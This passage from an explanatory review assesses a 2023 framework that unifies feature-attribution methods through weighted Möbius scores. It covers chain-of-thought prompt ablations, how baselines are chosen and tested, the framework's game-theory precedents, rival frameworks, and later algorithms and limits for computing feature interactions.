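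Some evidence supports this. The fragment *is "l"* fixed all 76 failures, though it is not a reasoning step. The paper also cites *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022), which rewrote worked examples so that the reasoning was wrong and tested InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, on 800 school maths problems. The model solved 48.5% when the examples had correct reasoning, 39.5% when the reasoning was invalid and 15.4% when the examples gave only answers. Examples with invalid reasoning therefore kept most of the benefit.

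However, the same study contradicts the stronger claim in the thesis. When Wang and colleagues scrambled the order of the reasoning, accuracy fell to 23.1%. When they replaced it with reasoning about unrelated people and numbers, accuracy fell to 11.0%, which is worse than with no reasoning. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld deleted phrases but never reordered them, so their data can't show whether order matters. Wang and colleagues also warn that their tests do not suit last-letter concatenation, where every step has the same wording and the order of the steps depends only on the order of the words in the name.

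A bigger problem is that the model could reason in its reply. With all three sentences removed, the worked example goes straight from the question to "The answer is ls". A model that copies this pattern will answer without first writing down the letters. Any fragment placed before the answer might break the pattern and prompt the model to spell out the steps, in which case step-by-step reasoning would still be producing the correct answers. The paper reports only the scores and not the replies, so it cannot rule this out. It also doesn't test the model without the worked example, a comparison that would show whether the example itself caused some of the 77 failures.

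Wang and colleagues read the replies and found that in almost all cases where the model reached the right answer after seeing invalid examples, it got there through valid steps of its own. In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the more closely a model's replies to maths problems followed the structure of a worked solution, the higher its accuracy, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.92 across five models. This fits the idea that examples help by getting the model to write out its work, though it doesn't prove that the structure caused the accuracy.

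The scoring rule may add to the confusion. If the code looks for the right letters anywhere in the text, a longer reply is more likely to contain them by accident. For a name like "Mike Carter", the answer is "er", which also appears in "letter". A phrase that makes the model write longer replies could then raise the score without improving the answers.

Results on the same task suggest that the reasoning in the examples can matter a great deal. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on four-word versions of the last-letter problem. The model solved 42% of the problems when given short worked examples and 88% when given long ones taken from a reasoning model. Its average output grew from 69 tokens to 494, so the long examples seem to have helped by making the model reason at greater length.

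Later research indicates that how much the examples matter depends largely on the model. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested recent models on maths problems and told them in every prompt to reason step by step. With that instruction, worked examples brought almost no improvement, and replacing half of the examples' text with "XXX" usually did little harm. Older and weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B, did benefit from the examples.

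By 2026, examples could even lower a model's accuracy. Pushkin, Albert Jiang (not Yifan Jiang) and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found that Mathstral, a small model specialised in maths, solved 83.8% of school problems with no examples and at most 74.2% with human-written ones. The general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 67.3% to about 80% with examples, but it reached 81.4% with the instruction "Let's think step by step" instead. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the examples' key phrases were essential.

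The content of the examples can still affect how models perform. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes reasoning models that copy steps from an example because it looks similar to the new problem, and then make mistakes. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of sentiment examples and updated the labels to match, so every example was still correct. Accuracy fell anyway, sometimes below the level with no examples. The effect was largest for smaller models and harder tasks.

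The method of deleting parts of a prompt has held up better than the key-phrase claim. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used an automatic search to shorten a worked example for translating programming requests into logical formulas. Across six models, they removed 65% of the characters on average without changing the formulas the models produced for two test inputs. The searches mostly kept labels and logical expressions and discarded ordinary prose. Such a search takes much less computation than testing every combination, but it finds only one set of parts that is enough to preserve the output. On the Bill Gates prompt, it could stop at sentence 1 and miss that sentence 2 works almost as well, which the full table of Möbius scores shows.

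### Testing the scores against known answers

Neither experiment had true attributions to check the scores against, and the thesis leaves such tests to future work. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld consider the "not" and "bad" scores a success because they match what a reader would expect, but matching expectations doesn't show that the scores are correct.

One month after the preprint, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, showed how to test feature interaction methods against known answers. They trained small networks on simple invented languages to tell valid strings from corrupted ones, until the networks made no mistakes. In one language, a string was valid if its first two symbols were identical. A network with perfect accuracy must compare those two symbols, so a good method should give that pair the strongest interaction.

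A method's success depended heavily on the baseline. On Jumelet and Zuidema's measure, a method gets 1 if it always ranks the right pair first, and random scores would get about 0.5. With the same weights $w(S,T)$ throughout, the Shapley interaction index reached 0.70 with a baseline of zeros and 1.00 with baselines sampled from the language. In a second language, made of nested brackets, it reached 0.56 with zeros and 1.00 when the baseline replaced each bracket with one of the other type.

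The ranking of baselines did not carry over to English. Jumelet and Zuidema applied the methods to RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and checked whether words interacted most strongly with the words they depend on grammatically. Here the Shapley interaction index did best with a baseline of zeros, scoring 0.75. They caution that it is not certain which interactions the model uses for English, so the lower score could reflect a flaw in the method or in the assumed answer. They did not test MI, even on the artificial languages, where the right answer was known.

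## How much of the framework was new, and what use has been made of it?

Most of the mathematics in the weighted Möbius score was known long before 2023. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld loosened the rule for the weights and connected the formula to causal mediation analysis. They gave no method for choosing weights and did not solve the problem of how much computation the score needs. Other researchers have since reduced that computation, building on different work.

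### What game theory already had

The Möbius score is the Harsanyi dividend, which the economist John Harsanyi used to analyse how players share a payoff. In *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), Lundstrom and Razaviyayn credit his 1963 work with the observation that the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the players involved. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens published the Shapley interaction index in 1999. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld cite Harsanyi, as well as Grabisch and Roubens, and leave out the game-theory proofs as "well-established in the literature".

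A closer precedent dates from 2006. Katsushige Fujimoto, Ivan Kojadinovic and Jean-Luc Marichal studied a broad class of interaction indices. Each index in the class measures how strongly the features in $S$ interact when certain other features are already present, and then takes a weighted average over all choices of those other features. They proved that every such index is also a weighted sum of Möbius scores. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, restate the result, which in the notation used here is

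$$\phi(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} q_t^s(n)\, m(T)$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, and $s$ and $t$ are the sizes of $S$ and $T$. The Shapley interaction index and the Möbius score belong to this class, with the same weights as before. Weights of $(1/2)^{t-s}$ give the Banzhaf interaction index, which counts every subset of the other features equally.

This is the weighted Möbius score with two restrictions: $T$ must contain all of $S$, and the weight can depend only on the sizes of the sets. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld, who do not cite the 2006 article, drop both restrictions. Only one of the eight methods in their paper, ArchAttribute, needs this extra freedom, because it uses the sets inside $S$ rather than the sets that contain it. The other seven already fit the older formula, as long as sets that a method does not score get a weight of zero.

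Looser weights would matter more to someone who wanted to treat features differently. For example, a researcher could give "not" 70% of the interaction in "not bad" and "bad" the other 30%. Their scores would then be 0.71 and −0.21, which still add up to 0.5, compared with a Shapley value of 0.05 for "bad". The framework permits any split, so a researcher must look elsewhere for a reason to choose one, such as the axioms behind the Shapley value.

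The link to causal mediation analysis is more plausibly new. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld extended the mediated interaction effect (MI) beyond three mediators, and to their knowledge nobody had used it for feature attribution before. The resulting numbers were not new, because MI equals the Möbius score, which the Shapley-Taylor index with $k = 3$ already gave every pair of features. The paper's contribution is to show that researchers in two fields were calculating the same quantity under different names.

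### Two frameworks from the same spring

Deng, Zou and colleagues reached a similar formula from calculus in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, published in March 2023, two months before the preprint. A Taylor expansion rewrites a smooth function as a sum of terms, each containing a product of powers of the features' distances from the baseline. Deng and colleagues group the terms by the features they contain. The terms that contain exactly the features in $S$ add up to the Harsanyi dividend of $S$. An attribution method is then a choice of how much of each term's effect to give to each feature.

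Their example is a model that recognises study rooms from the objects in a picture:

$$y = 3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$$

Each variable is 1 if its object is present and 0 otherwise. With all three objects present, the output is 5. The book's Shapley value is its own 3 points plus a third of the shared 2, or about 3.67. Occlusion, which removes one object at a time, gives the book all 5.

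Deng and colleagues also propose a test that Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld's framework lacks. A method passes if it gives a feature's independent effect entirely to that feature and divides each interaction only among the features involved, in shares that add up to the whole interaction. Occlusion fails because it would give 2 points each to the desk and the lamp and 5 to the book, a total of 9 for an output of 5. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both pass, but they can still disagree, as they did on $x_1^2 x_2$, so the test narrows the choice of method without settling it.

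Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld mentioned this work as a possible bridge to gradient-based methods. They do not cite Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, whose paper came out in the same month as theirs and covers much of the same ground. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call their building blocks synergies. A synergy is a Möbius score treated as a function of the input rather than a single number for one input.

That difference allows them to include Integrated Gradients. The functions $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^2 x_2$ are different even though their Möbius scores can be identical. When features raised to powers are multiplied together, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a share proportional to its exponent, so for $x_1^2 x_2$ it gives 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$.

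Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that synergies are the only interaction scores, over sets of every size, that meet four conditions:

- The scores have the efficiency property.
- A set gets zero if it contains a feature that never affects the output.
- Adding a function in which a set has no interaction does not change that set's score.
- A set gets zero if its features have no effect while all other features are at the baseline.

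This is a stronger case for the Möbius score than Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld make. They show that the score has useful properties, but not that it is the only score that has them.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also give uniqueness results for individual methods. The Shapley value is the only linear method that splits every synergy equally. Integrated Gradients is the only linear method that follows the exponent rule and meets a continuity condition, at least for functions that equal their Taylor expansions.

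Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients on $x_1^{100} x_2$, where both features are 2 and the baseline is zero. The Shapley value gives each feature half of the output, while Integrated Gradients gives the first feature 100/101 of it. They find the second split much more equitable. But setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, so an equal split is reasonable for someone who cares about what happens when a feature is missing. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that researchers need to decide what they want an attribution for before choosing a method.

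Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld could not have used the gradient-based parts of either framework on ChatGPT, since outside users see only its outputs.

### Bringing the removal method back in

All three frameworks from 2023 measure features against a baseline and focus on how to divide the result. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, also consider the choice of how to remove features. Functional ANOVA, a statistical technique, splits a function into a constant, an effect for each variable and an effect for each combination of variables. Fumagalli and colleagues show that, for a single input, these effects are the Möbius scores. If removing a feature means switching it to a fixed baseline, the effects are also Deng and colleagues' Taylor effects.

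Besides a fixed baseline and an average over the data, they consider averaging over only the values that are likely given the remaining features. This can create interactions that the model does not contain. Take the model $y = x_1 + x_2$, where both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and suppose that each is 1 above its average. Their formulas give the following Möbius scores:

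| Removal method | $m(\{1\})$ | $m(\{2\})$ | $m(\{1,2\})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all values | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over likely values | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

In the bottom row, knowing that $x_1$ is 1 above average raises the expected value of $x_2$ by 0.5, so each feature alone gets credit for part of the other. The interaction of −1 corrects for this double counting, even though the model only adds two numbers. A non-zero Möbius score can therefore reflect the data instead of the model, and the weight function does not indicate when this happens.

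The other half of their framework sorts methods by how much they count larger interactions, from "pure" through "partial" to "full" effects. The pure effect of a single feature is the same as PIE. Unlike Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld's framework, theirs also covers global explanations, which describe how much a feature matters across a whole dataset.

### The cost of scoring every set

Like an exact Shapley value, a full set of Möbius scores requires evaluating the model once for every subset of features, or $2^d$ times for $d$ features. Ten features require 1,024 evaluations. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld call this a bottleneck and leave it for future work.

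Scoring only single features and pairs takes far fewer evaluations. A pair's Möbius score depends only on the pair, its two members and the baseline, so ten features need 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 evaluations. The BERT experiment used only these scores. The Shapley value and TIE also depend on larger sets, so 56 evaluations are not enough for them unless the larger interactions are zero.

Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, found a way to include larger sets by assuming that only a few interactions matter. They borrowed from group testing, an idea that goes back to a 1943 proposal to test soldiers for syphilis by pooling their blood samples. Their algorithm works roughly as follows:

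1. Run the model on a small, carefully chosen collection of subsets. The outputs reveal sums of many Möbius scores at once.
2. Look for sums that contain only one non-zero score, and use additional runs to work out which set of features it belongs to.
3. Subtract that score from the other sums that include it. This may leave another sum with only one non-zero score, so repeat the process.

If $K$ of the scores for $n$ features are non-zero, the number of runs grows in proportion to $Kn$. If no interaction involves more than $t$ features, it grows only in proportion to $Kt \log n$. On artificial functions with 1,000 features and 100 non-zero scores, the algorithm recovered every score from about 100,000 runs, or $10^{-294}$ percent of the possible inputs.

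Kang and colleagues checked the assumption on three trained models with around 20 features each. A few thousand of the roughly one million Möbius scores were enough to reproduce the models' outputs almost perfectly. On breast cancer diagnosis and sentiment analysis, their algorithm's explanations matched the model better than Shapley values with the same number of terms. On multiple-choice questions, the algorithm had little advantage over the best scores for single features, probably because one sentence usually contained the answer.

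Their guarantees also assume that the non-zero interactions are scattered at random, though they acknowledge that real interactions tend to cluster. Repetition is a bigger problem, because if any one of 20 sentences is enough to produce a correct answer, all 1,048,575 Möbius scores are 1 or −1 and none can be ignored. The Bill Gates prompt comes close to this, since all seven of its Möbius scores have absolute values above 0.5.

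In 2025, Kang and several of the same colleagues followed up with SPEX, a method for finding interactions in large language models, and ProxySPEX, which needs fewer runs. ProxySPEX trains a substitute model made of decision trees to imitate the original, then calculates interactions from the substitute. Thies and colleagues point out that the amount of computation grows exponentially as the trees get deeper, and that the results describe the substitute instead of the original model.

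Their own method, ProxySHAP, also uses decision trees but calculates the interactions much faster. Each end point of a tree applies only when certain features are present and others are absent, so a short formula gives its Möbius scores. ProxySHAP then uses the 2006 result to convert these scores into whichever index the user wants. It supports up to ten indices, compared with at most four for earlier methods. This range is a benefit of writing many methods as weighted sums of the same quantities, though Thies and colleagues take that idea from Fujimoto's group, not from the 2023 preprint.

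ProxySHAP can also estimate the difference between the substitute and the original model and correct for it. The correction helps most with fewer than 30 features, and can make the scores worse when there are many features or when interactions involve more than two features. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and another leading method, often by orders of magnitude, and it worked with more than 1,000 features. Some of the models it explained were made of decision trees, which may have favoured it, but it also had lower errors on other types of model.

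### What a score for a pair can miss

Faster algorithms do not help if the scores leave out something important. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove that scores for pairs can leave out an important interaction. Their example is a model with three features, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. They remove a feature by replacing its value with a coin toss. If even one feature is removed, the average output is 1/2 whatever the other two are. The Möbius scores for single features and pairs are therefore all zero, and the set of all three has a score of 1/2 or −1/2.

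The Shapley interaction index gives each pair half of this, 1/4 or −1/4, even though no pair has an effect by itself. Aghilar and colleagues say the Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair zero, which hides the interaction. That is correct if $k$ is at least 3. With $k = 2$, the index divides the score among the three pairs, so each gets 1/6 or −1/6.

The weighted Möbius score can score the set of all three features directly, so the theorem does not undermine it. Aghilar and colleagues' proof shows that this set retains the full signal, and they say the theorem is not a universal impossibility result. The theorem does show a risk in the 56-evaluation shortcut, which would return only zeros for this model.

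Aghilar and colleagues have a broader objection to describing a feature's role with one signed number. They replace it with three numbers, based on how much the feature reduces the model's error in different contexts:

- Uniqueness is the smallest reduction in any context.
- Redundancy is the reduction when the feature is alone, minus the smallest reduction.
- Synergy is the largest reduction, minus the reduction when the feature is alone.

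In the three-feature model, each feature has a uniqueness and redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1/2. In the Bill Gates prompt, sentence 1 fixes every failure when it is alone and none when the other two sentences are present, so its redundancy is 1 and its uniqueness and synergy are 0. These three numbers are much clearer than its Shapley value of 0.407.

All three numbers can be calculated from a full set of Möbius scores, because those scores determine the payoff of every subset. But finding the largest and smallest reductions is not a weighted sum, so no fixed weight function can produce them, and like ArchDetect they fall outside the framework.

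Aghilar and colleagues also tested the approach on all 1,024 combinations of ten attention heads in the language model GPT-2. Attention heads are the components that move information between words. Three heads seemed almost irrelevant when tested one at a time but made substantial contributions in pairs. This supports Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld's decision to look at interactions inside language models, although the two studies measured different things.

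### Publication and later use

A copy of Jiang's CV from 2024 lists the preprint as under review, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists only the preprint version. Neither Thies and colleagues nor Aghilar and colleagues cite the preprint. In their introduction, Fumagalli and colleagues name five earlier unifying frameworks, including the two rivals from 2023, but not this one. These omissions don't show that the framework is poor, since anyone who needs the formulas can take them from the older game-theory literature.

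Jiang has since worked on error-controlled interaction discovery, which aims to limit how many of the reported interactions are false. The weighted Möbius score has no such control. It assigns a number to every set of features, and users have to decide which numbers are large enough to take seriously.
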